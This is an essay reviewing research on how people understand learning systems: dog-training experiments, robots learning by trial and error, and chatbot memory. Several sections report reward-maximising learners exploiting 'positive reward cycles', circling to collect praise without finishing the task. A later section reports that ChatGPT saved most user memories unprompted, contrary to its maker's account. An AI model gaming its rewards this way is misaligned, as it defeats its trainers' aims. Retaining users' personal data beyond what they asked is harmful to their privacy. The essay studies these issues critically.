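Suppose an owner wants a dog to follow a path to the house and stay out of the garden. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) describes two kinds of learner the owner might have in mind. One is a reward-maximising learner, which tries to collect as much praise as it can. The other is an action-feedback learner, which takes praise to mean that its last action was right and scolding to mean that it was wrong.

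Ho's thesis, *Teaching Agents with Evaluative Feedback*, sets out the formulas. At step t the learner is in state s(t), here a particular tile, and takes an action a(t). The teacher responds with feedback f(t), a number from −1 for the worst punishment to +1 for the best reward. A reward-maximising learner values the action at

q(s(t), a(t)) = f(t) + γ f(t+1) + γ² f(t+2) + …

where f(t+1), f(t+2) and so on are the feedback for its later steps. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future feedback counts compared with feedback now. The learner eventually chooses the actions that make q as high as possible. An action-feedback learner scores the action at

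j(s(t), a(t)) = f(t)

and in each state prefers the action with the highest j. When γ is 0 the two formulas are identical, so the learners can only come apart if the reward-maximiser looks ahead.

### How a dog can profit by never going home

The experiments used a three-by-three grid of tiles. The dog starts at the bottom left. The path runs up the left side and along the top to the house in the top right corner. The other four tiles are garden. The correct route is up, up, right, right.

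Now suppose the dog stops one step short of the house and returns to the start through the garden: up, up, right, down, down, left. An owner who praises each correct step at +0.5 and scolds each wrong one at −0.5 will praise the first three steps and scold the two that follow. The owner will also praise the last step, because it takes the dog out of the garden. The circuit earns

4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = +1

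and the dog is back where it started, able to earn the same again. Researchers call this a positive reward cycle.

Whether a reward-maximising dog keeps circling depends on the discount factor γ. If entering the house also earns +0.5, going straight home is worth 0.5 × (1 + γ + γ² + γ³). With γ at 0.9, this comes to 1.72, while circling for ever is worth 2.04. With γ at 0.5, going home is worth more (0.94 against 0.81). The owner could stop the circling by rewarding only the last step, or by punishing the dog more for leaving the path. An action-feedback learner would go home in any case, because it does not add up future praise.

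### What people's feedback would have taught

In the first experiment, 39 people recruited online each saw 24 dogs make a single move, which covered every possible move on the grid. They responded to each move with a slider that ran from a mild electric shock through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats. Ho and colleagues could then add up each person's responses to the moves in any route. The six-step loop had a positive total for 36 of the 39 people, and the average total was +1.20.

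A learner will not always follow a profitable loop, because going home may be worth more. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, therefore calculated what a reward-maximising learner would do with each person's feedback. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, the learner would have ended up in some loop for 38 of the 39 people.

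When asked, 35 participants said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all. They knew that a dog would like this sequence but apparently did not notice that they were offering it. This fits Norman's observation that people have little ability to "run" their mental models.

The 2015 analysis found two common patterns of feedback. Seventeen people broadly rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones, as the action-feedback model predicts. Another 17 rewarded any step onto a path tile, even one that led away from the house, so a dog could have gained more reward than punishment just by pacing back and forth. Only one person's feedback suited a reward-maximiser. The experiment therefore suggests that people did not have a reward-maximiser in mind, but it is less clear what kind of learner they did have in mind.

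The slider mixed words with physical rewards, and people may use words to inform the dog and biscuits to motivate it. The 2019 paper therefore tested the two kinds of feedback separately with 80 more people. Half could give only physical feedback, from a shock to a biscuit, and half only spoken feedback, from a harsh scolding to strong praise. Feedback from 36 of the 40 people in the physical group and 35 of the 40 in the spoken group made at least one loop profitable.

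### Judging the progress of a scripted dog

In the second experiment in 2015, researchers asked 37 people to train a single dog over eight game days. The researchers had scripted all the dog's moves. It made only wrong moves on the first two days, then improved, and walked the correct route on days six and seven. On the eighth day it walked the six-step loop, and 24 of the 37 people gave it more reward than punishment for doing so.

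After each day, participants rated the dog's ability and, from the second day, its improvement. Ho and colleagues compared these ratings with the scripted probability that the dog would choose correctly. The mean correlation was 0.93 for ability and 0.85 for improvement. The 2019 paper reports the same experiment again, but gives correlations of 0.95 for ability and only 0.44 for improvement. In a longer version with 41 people, the correlations were 0.93 and 0.49, so the lower figure for improvement is probably more accurate.

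The correlation for ability is less impressive than it looks, because someone could have scored highly without ever looking at the dog. Over the first seven days, the scripted probability of a correct move was 0, 0, 0.55, 0.9, 0.9, 1 and 1. Assuming that the dog improved by the same amount every day would have given a correlation of 0.92. On the days analysed in the longer version, the same assumption would have given 0.96, which is higher than the participants' score. Ratings of improvement are a stricter test, because scoring well requires noticing when the dog made its big advances. Participants did only moderately well on these ratings.

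People can probably tell how far a learner has progressed when they know the correct route and see every move, as these participants did. Those conditions are more favourable than those of a feed, where users see neither the goal nor most of what the system does.

They also made the more basic mistake of thinking their feedback affected the dog, when it had no effect. Nobody rated the dog "not responsive at all", and the average rating for responsiveness was 3.45 out of 5. All 37 rated their training above the middle of a seven-point scale. The researchers had told them, as they had told the people who solved the fixed word puzzles, that the system would respond to them, and what they saw was consistent with this. They could have tested it by scolding the dog for correct moves, but people who believed their feedback worked had good reason to avoid teaching the dog the wrong thing.

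Participants reduced their rewards as the dog improved. In the longer version, the loop earned an average of +0.19 after seven perfect days, which was not significantly different from zero. Feedback therefore becomes less exploitable the longer training goes well, but this helps little when a learner starts circling early, because its trainer never sees seven perfect days.

### Dogs that really learned

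In the last part of the 2019 paper, 540 people in three experiments trained learners that responded to their feedback, unlike a scripted dog, which cannot exploit it. Four of the six algorithms maximised reward. The other two, called "action-signaling" learners, used the feedback to infer the route the teacher had in mind. Training lasted ten game days, with up to ten steps a day. The learner appeared as a dog in two of the experiments and as a four-year-old boy called Alex in the third. Alex had to reach the bathroom without treading mud into a white carpet.

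People taught all six kinds of learner to stay on the path, but had much more success getting the action-signaling learners to the end of it. The reward-maximisers often stayed on the path collecting praise without entering the house. They could learn the task, however, as simulated teachers taught all six kinds by giving a large reward for entering the house and otherwise only punishing mistakes.

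The participants could see the dog failing to go home, yet they did not reduce their rewards for correct steps any more than people training action-signaling learners did. In one experiment they rewarded the algorithms that planned ahead slightly more generously, and these were the algorithms best able to exploit them. Ho and colleagues point out that the better an algorithm was at maximising reward, the worse people tended to be at training it.

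This is the strongest evidence that people misjudge such learners, because participants could see the effects of their feedback and had time to correct it. However, it is direct evidence only of what they did, not of what they believed. Some may have realised that the dog was collecting praise but felt unable to withhold it for a correct step. Participants also thought of the learner as a dog or a child, and might have expected something different from a robot.

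According to the 2019 paper, positive reward cycles are a common mistake even among people who understand reinforcement learning, so a lack of technical training does not fully explain them.

### Why people treat rewards as messages

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) had already raised this problem in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, where they let people control a simulated robot's reward signal to test whether the rewards people give are compatible with those the algorithm expects. A companion paper by Thomaz and Breazeal reported evidence that people used rewards to guide the robot's future actions as well as to give feedback on past ones. If someone gives a reward to encourage the robot's next action, a standard algorithm will credit the reward to the action the robot has just finished.

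Treating feedback as a message makes sense between people. In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) describe a father who praises his daughter for sharing her toys. If she shares only to earn praise, she has no reason to continue once he leaves the room, but she may keep sharing if she takes the praise to mean that sharing is worthwhile. Messages also take less work than incentives, because a teacher who relies on incentives has to make sure that the rewards and punishments along a detour never add up to a net gain, which gets harder as the task gets longer.

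Mott and Solomon (2025) found that lay people think different types of punishment communicate different things to the recipient. When a recipient mistook one type for another, people predicted that the recipient would later act in line with the mistaken belief. The study was about punishing people, but the same reasoning would lead a trainer to expect a dog to respond to what the trainer meant by a reward.

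### Which learners people teach best

If people expect a learner to take feedback as a message, they should do best when it does, but *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found a more complicated pattern. The researchers recruited 791 people and analysed data from 749, each of whom trained three dogs on a row of four tiles with a door at the right-hand end.

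The dog started beside the door, and the goal was to teach it to head for the door from every tile. It would never visit the far tiles if it went straight to the door, so the teacher first had to teach it to move away and then undo that lesson. An ideal teacher needed 11 steps on average. Participants had up to 40, and those who succeeded typically took 20 to 25.

Everyone could see a "brain scanner" that displayed the dog's current preferences. For about half the participants, the display also previewed how those preferences would change as they moved the feedback slider. The table gives the share of dogs that people trained successfully.

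| Learner | With preview | Without preview |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising, γ = 0 | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Reward-maximising, γ = 0.1 | 47.1% | 46.5% |
| Reward-maximising, γ = 0.45 | 36.9% | 35.2% |
| Reward-maximising, γ = 0.9 | 21.9% | 24.6% |
| Action-signaling, adds up past feedback | 30.1% | 33.3% |
| Action-signaling, averages past feedback | 26.7% | 26.3% |

Success fell steadily as the learner gave more weight to the future, which agrees with the earlier experiments. The preview showed people exactly how a reward would change the dog's preferences, but not which sequence of rewards to give. It made no significant difference to success, although it slightly reduced the number of steps that successful teachers needed.

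The task probably explains why the action-signaling learners did poorly, in apparent contradiction of the 2019 findings. A reward-maximiser with γ at 0 also judges each action only by the feedback for that action, but it replaces old feedback with new more quickly. All the reward-maximisers had a learning rate of 0.9, so the latest feedback almost completely overwrote what came before. Suppose a teacher punishes a move three times at −1 and then rewards it once at +1. The reward-maximiser's score for the move jumps from about −1.0 to +0.8. A learner that averages its feedback only gets to −0.5 and needs four rewards in total before its score is positive, which is a serious handicap in a task where the teacher must undo an early lesson.

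Chuang and colleagues conclude that people prefer a student that is short-sighted and changes its behaviour readily. The preference for short-sightedness is well supported. They did not vary the learning rate among the reward-maximisers, so the preference for readily changing behaviour is inferred from comparing them with the action-signaling learners, which also differed in other ways.

### Changing the algorithm to suit the teacher

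People misjudge a reward-maximiser, but one could equally say that it is the wrong algorithm for learning from people. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) took this view in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* and designed a learner around the way people give feedback.

They first showed that people's feedback on an action depends on how well the dog had behaved before. Online participants trained a virtual dog after hearing that it was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at reaching a goal without crossing some green squares. They watched two walks that matched this description, then a third in which every dog took a safe but slow detour. Participants rewarded the first step of the detour as an improvement if the dog had been bad, giving it an average of +9.8 on a scale from −50 to 50. They punished the same step if the dog had been alright (−18.3 on average) or good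 (−10.8).

The researchers argue that such feedback resembles a quantity called the advantage,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q(s, a) is the long-run value of taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the value of what the learner currently tends to do there. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. For a learner that nearly always takes the worst one, the middle action has an advantage of about +5. Once the learner nearly always takes the best one, the middle action's advantage is about −5. The best action's own advantage shrinks towards zero as it becomes a habit, which matches the way people reduce their praise.

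Their algorithm, COACH, uses a person's feedback in place of the advantage. Positive feedback makes the recent actions more likely, and negative feedback makes them less likely. The size of a reward affects only the size of the change, so a trainer can give less praise over time without doing harm. An earlier algorithm, TAMER, learns to predict the feedback that each action will get, and it had trouble when the praise decreased. In one test, the researchers taught a robot to stay still near a ball by giving many rewards in quick succession. When they later gave it a single reward for staying still, the robot moved off, because one reward was less than TAMER had learned to predict.

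Using COACH, a small wheeled robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. Using TAMER, it learned only the three simplest. But the trainer was one of the paper's co-authors, who knew how both algorithms worked and deliberately used techniques from animal training. The demonstration shows that COACH can learn from skilled feedback, but not how well it would learn from a lay user.

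Later work extended the method without settling that question. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) combined COACH with deep neural networks. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls the tests of that version simplistic toy problems. It adds that experiments on another method, which treats feedback as evidence of what the teacher wants, used a simulated teacher instead of people. The best evidence that lay people can teach such learners is still the 2019 experiment with dogs and Alex, which used a grid of nine tiles.

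A designer who builds the learner around its teachers also has to guess what their feedback means, which varies between people and over time. Some people praise only progress towards the goal, others praise anything permissible, and the same person may stop praising a step once the learner has mastered it. Anyone who trains a system on human ratings, including chatbot makers, has to choose an interpretation. Users usually cannot see which one the designer chose, so they may keep giving feedback suited to a different learner.

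## Watching robots learn by trial and error

In the dog experiments, all the learner's rewards came from the person training it. Many robots instead learn from rewards their programmers built in, while the people around them mainly watch. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied what people infer about such robots without being able to influence them. A trainer's beliefs affect the feedback they give, which changes how the learner behaves, so it helps to study the beliefs separately from the feedback.

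The researchers began by interviewing nine people, five of them students who already knew something about reinforcement learning. The participants watched videos of a simulated character learning to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, and said aloud what they thought was going on. The researchers drew four themes from these 264 statements: the character's goals, its knowledge, how it made decisions and how it learned. In the main study, 34 people recruited online each watched six clips of two other robots and answered an open question on each theme after every clip, giving 816 responses in total.

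### A cleaning robot and a pushing robot

One robot had to clean two patches of dirt in a room of 64 tiles, avoid the vases and leave by the exit. It used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table with one number, Q, for each move the robot could make in each situation. Q estimates how much reward will follow from that move. After every move, the robot updates the estimate:

Q(new) = Q(old) + α × (r + γ × best next Q − Q(old))

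Here r is the reward just received, α is the learning rate and γ is the discount on future reward. "Best next Q" is the highest value among the moves now open to the robot, so it learns partly from its own estimates of future reward. It usually makes the move with the highest Q but sometimes explores by moving at random.

The other robot was an arm that had to push a box of medication across a table to within a patient's reach. The arm had too many possible movements to list in a lookup table, so it used an algorithm called deep deterministic policy gradient, which trains two neural networks. The "actor" chooses a movement, and the "critic" estimates how much reward the movement will lead to. Training adjusts the critic to fit the rewards received, and the actor to favour movements that the critic rates highly. The arm's rewards depended on distance, with a bonus of 1,000 for delivering the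 box.

To make the videos, the researchers saved a snapshot of the cleaning robot after every 500 of its 10,000 attempts and recorded each snapshot in action. They cut the resulting 94-second video into an early, a middle and a late clip, and did the same with the arm. Someone living with the cleaning robot would have to watch hundreds of attempts to see the change these viewers saw in a few seconds.

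Before watching the clips, participants also read an introduction to reinforcement learning and a description of each robot's task and rewards. They therefore knew that the robots were learning and what they were learning to do, so the study is weak evidence of what people would infer from behaviour alone.

### What the observers inferred

After each clip, participants estimated as a percentage how far the robot had learned its task. Their estimates rose steadily for both robots. They thought the cleaning robot learned faster at first and the arm learned faster later, which matched the rewards the robots were collecting. As with the scripted dog, the rise alone is weak evidence of good judgement. The change in which robot they thought was learning faster is better evidence, since nothing in the task descriptions suggested it.

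The researchers sorted the answers on each theme into four kinds:

| Theme | Kinds of inference | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Completing the task; doing it well; learning about the surroundings; no goal | "to clean the room efficiently" |
| Knowledge | What the task is; how to do it; what is where; no knowledge | "it has learned what furniture is" |
| Decisions | At random; from experience; from expected results; no decisions | "mostly moves at random" |
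| Learning mechanisms | Exploring; feedback; reasoning; no learning | "The robot learns by trying different patterns" |

These inferences changed as the robots improved. Statements that a robot lacked knowledge, for example, had almost disappeared by the last clips. Participants also rated all four themes as relevant to the robots' learning, but the questionnaire asked about each theme, so the ratings don't show that people would think of the themes unprompted. The interviews are better evidence for that.

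Hilpert and colleagues catalogued the inferences without scoring their accuracy. Some match the algorithms well. Both robots did learn by trial and error, and the interviewee who said "it is just mapping certain actions to certain states" came close to describing a Q table. Others gave the robots abilities they didn't have. One participant thought the cleaning robot had split the room into four quadrants and learned where the obstacles were in each, but its table held only values for individual moves. An interviewee thought the character on the lake wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its rewards did not include safety.

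### How a robot can learn without showing it

Three of the researchers later went back to the same answers to look for mistakes about learning. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Grounding Insight*, report three patterns:

- Observers mistook exploration for an absence of learning. "The robot is not learning here at all," one wrote.
- They overlooked gradual gains. One participant thought that the robot's knowledge had vanished when it made another error, and another put a success down to "an accidental movement".
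- They misread how the robot handled its subgoals. One thought that avoiding furniture was clearly a primary goal, and that the robot got stuck whenever furniture was in the way.

The paper's explanation is that people equate learning with visible success. This is compatible with the accurate progress ratings, because the researchers measured actual progress by the rewards each robot collected, which also reflect success. People can follow a robot's performance closely and still miss learning that has not yet affected it.

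A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that the cleaning robot has a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount of 0.95, that all its values start at zero, and that its only reward is 1 for reaching the exit. The first time it gets there, the value of its last move rises to

0 + 0.1 × (1 − 0) = 0.1

The move before that gains nothing, because the last move was still worth zero when the robot made it. If the robot succeeds again by the same route, the value of the second-to-last move becomes

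0 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.95 × 0.1 − 0) = 0.0095

and the value of the last move rises to 0.19. A third success adds only about 0.0009 to the move before those two. Each success carries the information back by one move, and crossing the room from corner to corner takes at least 14. The robot would therefore have to succeed at least 14 times before its very first move gained any value.

After two successes, the robot's visible behaviour depends on how it chooses its moves. If it always takes the move with the highest value, it will now go the right way from the last two tiles, since even 0.0095 is more than zero. Everywhere else its values are still tied at zero, so it wanders as before. Other robots choose at random but favour moves with higher values. Under one common formula, a value of 0.0095 would raise the chance of picking the right move out of four from 25% to about 25.2%. In both cases the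 robot has learned something, but its next attempt will probably look as aimless as its first.

*Grounding Insight* reports the same delay in a simulated cleaning robot with this learning rate and discount. The robot's largest prediction errors, which drive its updates, came in roughly the first 2,400 steps, before it collected visibly more reward. Smaller updates continued after its rewards had levelled off. Someone judging by the robot's success would have noticed the learning late and thought it had ended while it was still going on.

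The reanalysis is less informative about how common these mistakes are, because the paper quotes examples of them but does not count them. Some of the quoted statements are also partly right. One participant wrote that the robot "seems to be making its decisions randomly", which fairly describes a Q-learner whose values are still mostly zero. Each attempt in the videos also came from a saved snapshot that no longer changed, so the robot was learning only between the attempts that people saw.

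### How people would have helped

After each clip, the same 34 people also said how they would help the robot learn. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, analysed these 204 answers by what prompted the help, its aim, how the person would give it and their overall approach. Some participants would have acted as coaches, praising the robot, correcting it or showing it what to do. Others, more like engineers, wanted to give it better sensors or new software. A third group would have redesigned the task, for instance by removing some of the vases. Some would have left the robot alone, which is reasonable when a learner needs time to explore.

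In many of their answers, participants assumed that a robot could be told facts. They wanted to give it a map, or to "let the robot know where the dirt's and vase are". The dog experiments showed that people often use rewards as messages, and here they wanted to send actual messages. Neither robot could have used them, since both learned only from the results of their own movements. Another participant wrote that "the robot needs to be programmed to learn from its mistakes", although it was already doing so.

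These answers are only indirect evidence of what people believed. The question invited them to imagine any kind of help, so someone who suggested a map may have been proposing a better robot. Participants also had no chance to test their ideas. Someone who explained the room to the robot and then watched it hit the same vase might soon have changed their mind.

### Comparing what a teacher meant with what the robot learned

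In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (Richter, Wersing and Vollmer, 2025), 150 people taught a virtual robot to fill a three-by-three grid with tokens so that no colour, shape or size appeared twice in any row or column. In each lesson, participants showed the robot three tokens. If all three were blue, it learned the concept "blue", and if they were three different colours, it learned the concept of different colours. Participants had to work this out for themselves, but they did find out whether their ideas worked. The researchers used a simple learner that followed fixed rules because they wanted to test the feedback that teachers received. The results may not carry over to robots that learn by trial and error.

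Participants had up to 25 lessons and typed the purpose of each one in ten words or fewer. The robot could not read what they typed. A separate program, the "supervisor", used a large language model to match their words to concepts, and then calculated a mismatch score:

mismatch = 1 − (learned concepts that the teacher intended ÷ all learned concepts)

A score of 0 means the teacher intended everything the robot learned, and 1 means the teacher intended none of it. The score is also 1 if the robot learned nothing. Suppose someone wants to teach "small" and shows a small red square, a small blue triangle and a small yellow circle. By the rules above, the robot can learn "small", "different colours" and "different shapes" from these tokens. The teacher intended only one of the three, so the mismatch score is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. The supervisor based its feedback on the average score over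 all the lessons so far.

The formula does not count intended concepts that the robot fails to learn. In one of the paper's examples, a teacher wants to show different shapes and colours but the robot learns only the colours. The formula gives a mismatch of 0, yet the paper reports 0.5, the result of dividing by the number of intended concepts. This leaves some doubt about exactly what the supervisor's feedback measured.

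One group of 50 received this feedback. A second group heard only whether the robot had learned anything in the last lesson, and a third got no feedback from the supervisor. All three groups could see the robot attempt the puzzle after every fifth lesson. On average, the first group taught the robot 10.5 of the 13 concepts, the second 9.5 and the third 8.9. The first group's advantage over the third is fairly secure (p = 0.003), but its advantage over the second was barely significant in a one-sided test. A two-sided test, which allows for a difference in either direction, would have given a p-value of about 0.10.

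Feedback about intentions should help more than performance feedback, which can be positive even when the robot learns the wrong lesson. Someone might try to teach three different sizes but pick two tokens of the same size by mistake, and all three tokens might happen to be blue. The robot learns "blue", so performance feedback is positive and the teacher may conclude that the lesson on sizes worked. The mismatch score for that lesson is 1.

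However, participants did not feel that they understood the robot. When asked whether they had a correct mental model of how it learned, the first group gave an average rating of 2.1 out of 5, slightly below the other two groups. They also had little idea how the supervisor calculated its score, and all three groups were very frustrated. Richter and colleagues treat the first group's faster teaching as a sign of better understanding, but acknowledge that they found no improvement in explicit understanding. Participants may instead have repeated whatever earned good feedback. By contrast, explaining the AuPair music recommender directly to its users improved their scores on a test of how it worked.

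### Signals that show what a robot has learned

Feedback about each lesson requires the teacher to state a purpose every time. Some researchers have looked for signals that a robot could give while it learns. *Grounding Insight* proposes a signal called Insight, meant to correct the belief that an exploring robot isn't learning. Insight is based on the temporal difference error, the bracketed part of the Q-learning formula, which is the gap between the value the robot expected and what it then found. It is the average size of this error over the last five steps, whether the results were better or worse than expected.

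In the earlier calculation, the first success produces an error of 1 on the last move and zero on the moves before it, so Insight is 0.2. The second success produces errors of 0.095 and 0.9 on the last two moves, so Insight is 0.199, almost as high as the first time, although the robot still appears to be wandering. The researchers suggest presenting this signal to people as something like an "Aha!" moment.

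Insight has been tested only in simulation, so nobody knows how people would interpret it. In the simulation, the cleaning robot's strongest signals came when it broke a vase. An observer might interpret such a signal as distress or a fault.

Matarese, Sciutti and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparency of TD-RL Robotic Systems with a Human Teacher*, tested a related display on people. Their humanoid robot, iCub, had to learn a sequence of balls to point at, and 23 people rated its choices with a joystick. In one session it only pointed, while in the other it also looked at a ball before pointing, moved its hand hesitantly when uncertain, and changed its facial expression according to the temporal difference error. People gave feedback earlier when the robot showed these signals, often as soon as it looked at a ball, and they liked it more. The experiment did not measure whether they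 judged its learning more accurately.

An earlier experiment did measure this. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019), 87 people taught a virtual learner to sort objects into three bins. Objects in an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and those in an outer ring in the bin with the same shape. Whenever the teacher picked an object, the learner moved to the bin it predicted was correct. Afterwards, teachers rated how well the learner understood each rule, and the researchers compared these ratings with its actual performance.

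The signal made these ratings more accurate for some learners. It helped with both rules when the learner started with no preferred rule. It also helped people judge a learner that could never learn the outer-ring rule because it could not take shape into account, though they spent more lessons on it before realising this. Only a learner that started with a strong preference for the nearest bin sorted better as a result. Everyone taught without the signal first, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

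The signal was less effective when people had to work out what it meant. In a second experiment, a real robot looked towards the bin it expected, and the researchers did not explain why. Nine of the 17 participants realised that the gaze reflected the robot's belief about the sorting rule, and they became better at judging how well it understood one of the two rules. The other eight thought the robot was watching where the object came from or nodding to show it had understood, and their judgements did not improve.

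More explicit displays leave less to interpret. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) includes a small experiment in which 12 people corrected a robot arm as it assembled a chair. When people could see only the arm's movements, they misjudged which chair leg it was working on in 35% of trials, and so corrected the wrong part of the task. They made no such mistakes when a screen or an augmented-reality headset showed the points the arm had learned to reach. The screen marked each point green if the robot was confident and red if it was not, while headset users wore a wristband that squeezed when the robot was unsure. But the displays showed where the arm was about to go, so naming the right leg was easy. Predicting how the arm would handle an unfamiliar chair would be a harder test of whether people knew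 what it had learned.

A robot's signals can also make people believe it is learning when it isn't. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 papers on teaching robots and compared when each robot updated itself with when its teacher could have noticed. A robot that updates at every step may seem to learn only when its behaviour changes enough to see. Some robots never updated but still seemed to learn because of their scripted movements or gaze. One of them appears in *Robots Show Us How to Teach Them* (Vollmer, Mühlig and colleagues, 2014), which found that a robot's feedback strongly affected how people demonstrated actions to it. According to Dallas and colleagues, people adjusted their timing and exaggerated their movements for such robots, but this had no effect on what the robots did later.

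## What chatbots remember and learn from conversations

Some robots in teaching experiments seemed to learn even though they never updated themselves. Similarly, a chatbot can seem to have learned a correction when the correction is only in its context. But some chatbots now also save part of what users tell them for use in later conversations.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of memory. Contextual memory is everything in the context, including the conversation so far. External memory is information the product stores outside the model, such as notes about the user or records of past chats, and copies into the context of later conversations. Parametric memory is what training has encoded in the model weights, which change only when the company trains the model further.

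| Where the trace is | How soon it can affect replies | Whose replies it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Context | In the next reply | The same user's, in that conversation |
| Stored notes and past chats | Often in the next conversation | The same user's, in later conversations |
| Model weights | When the company releases a model trained on the chat, which may take months | Those of everyone who uses the new model |

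Lin describes two opposite mistakes. One is to think that a chatbot learns from every chat and remembers everything about its user, and the other is to think that it remembers nothing. Each belief is true of one kind of memory and false of another. The article makes a conceptual argument and does not measure how many people make either mistake.

### Adapting within a conversation

A chatbot can adapt to people without storing anything about them. Vanderlyn, Väth and Vu (2024), in *Investigating the effect of Mental Models in User Interaction*, had 63 people ask about business travel expenses, each using one of three systems. The first immediately gave a ready-made answer to every question. The second went through all the questions in a fixed script. The third used a person's wording to determine whether to answer immediately or ask something first. It had learned to do this through reinforcement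 learning before the experiment.

The adaptive system succeeded in 77% of conversations, compared with 57% for the system that answered immediately and 44% for the script. Participants rated eight expectations before and after using a system, such as whether they would need to use keywords. In the adaptive group, only two ratings changed significantly. People became less likely to think they had to ask a specific question, and more likely to expect a personalised answer. Vanderlyn and colleagues conclude that the system behaved much as people already expected. But the first ratings were about chatbots in general and the second were about the system each person had used, so this change may explain some of the differences.

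The researchers did not ask whether people thought the system was adapting. Participants would have had trouble telling, since each used only one system. Someone who got a direct answer could not know that a vaguer question would have led to three more questions.

### Four beliefs about chatbot memory

For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China about how chatbots remember, using ChatGPT as the main example. The participants were 19 to 27 years old and well educated, and many were students. The researchers found four mental models but did not report how many people held each one.

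Whether these beliefs were right depends on when people held them. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026), ChatGPT first got a memory in April 2024, as a list of saved notes. In April 2025 it also began to draw on past chats not in the list. In June 2026 OpenAI began introducing a version in which a background process keeps revising a broader summary of the user. Zhang and colleagues do not date their interviews, but one participant used GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, so at least that interview took place after the first version of memory was introduced, and perhaps after the second.

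Some participants thought that memory lasted for only one dialogue, and one said that it "can only be maintained in the same dialogue window". This was true of ChatGPT until April 2024, and it is still true of chatbots that have no memory feature. After that date it was false for anyone who had ChatGPT's memory feature switched on, but for the next year only saved notes carried over between chats, so a person with few notes would have seen little to contradict it. Participants started new chats to get rid of a misunderstanding. The error is more serious now because the misunderstanding may carry over into the new chat.

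Other participants thought of memory as an extension of the training data. One wondered whether the company relabelled past chats and put them into the model. This did not explain how ChatGPT knows a user's job the next day, and it still doesn't, because the product stores such details outside the model. The same participant reasonably worried that the company was training on the chats, since OpenAI does train on many of them.

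A third group, often people with some technical knowledge, saw memory as active processing. One person described a system that analyses what the user types, extracts the important points and puts them in a separate "memory", which closely matches the saved notes of 2024. Another called memory the model's "own summary of the input", which fits the 2026 version better than the one available at the time. Someone else described it as "the stacking of text content", which is a fair account of the context. Zhang and colleagues put these ideas in one category, but they lead to different predictions, since nothing would carry over to a new chat if memory were only stacked text.

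Many participants said they did not know how memory worked, and one was not sure it existed. An AI researcher in the sample had never used it. Saying they did not know was sensible, because the product was changing so quickly.

One participant thought that memory meant uploading a document, which ChatGPT would then use to tailor its answers to the user's preferences. Zhang and colleagues class this as a misunderstanding, but the belief has become more accurate since the interviews. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, updated in October 2026, lists files in the user's library among the things that memory can draw on, along with past chats and connected apps such as Gmail. The sources available depend on the user's plan and region.

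Participants also blamed memory for problems that probably had another cause. One complained that a chatbot revising some code "seemed to always remember my first requirement", and could fix the problem only by starting again. Zhang and colleagues report this as a case of inaccurate memory. A simpler explanation is that the first requirement was still in the context, which would also explain why starting again worked.

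### What ChatGPT saved, and who asked it to

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined what ChatGPT had saved about its users. Eighty regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, requested their data from OpenAI under European privacy law and donated their chat histories. The histories of 65 users contained a total of 2,050 saved memories.

The researchers detected a user request for only 84 of these memories, or 4%. They searched the message before each memory for words such as "remember", "save" and "note that", so they would have missed a request like "from now on, call me Sam". Missed requests are unlikely to change this share much, given the results of a larger study. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, analysed the donated histories of 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Their search covered four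 languages and allowed for misspellings, and they found that ChatGPT had saved more than 95% of memories unprompted.

These figures are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account in *Dreaming*, which describes saved memories as relying on strong cues such as an instruction to remember something. Such instructions were rare in the donated data, so anyone who believed that ChatGPT kept only what they told it to keep was wrong about nearly all the saved memories. Both studies counted only saved memories, so they leave out whatever ChatGPT took from past chats by other means.

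About 52% of the memories in Dash and colleagues' data described the user's state of mind, most often something the user wanted. About 28% contained personal data as European law defines it, and 7% contained data in the law's specially protected categories, such as health. The last two percentages are rough, because a language model assigned the labels, and they matched human annotators' labels only 74% of the time.

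Most memories reflected what users had said, though the headline figure overstates how well this is established. Dash and colleagues report that 84% of memories were "directly grounded" in what users wrote. The method section shows that this is an average share of words. On average, 84% of the words in a memory also appeared somewhere in the user's history, and a long history will contain most common words anyway. A second test is more informative. The researchers had a language model judge whether each memory followed from the history:

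- 77% repeated or paraphrased something in it.
- 14% were logical inferences from it.
- 5% had weak support.
- 4% had no support, or the history contradicted them.

In one case with weak support, a user asked for "bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT saved a note that the user likes Nirvana. Some low scores were unfair because the judge had no access to files users uploaded. Other scores may have been too generous because the history given to the judge included earlier memories, so a mistaken note could count as support for a later one.

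A user could find such mistakes by checking the list of saved notes. The newer version is harder to check. OpenAI says the summary it shows users may leave out some of what ChatGPT can draw on. A list of sources may appear below a reply, but it may not include everything that shaped the reply.

### Whether people know that companies train on chats

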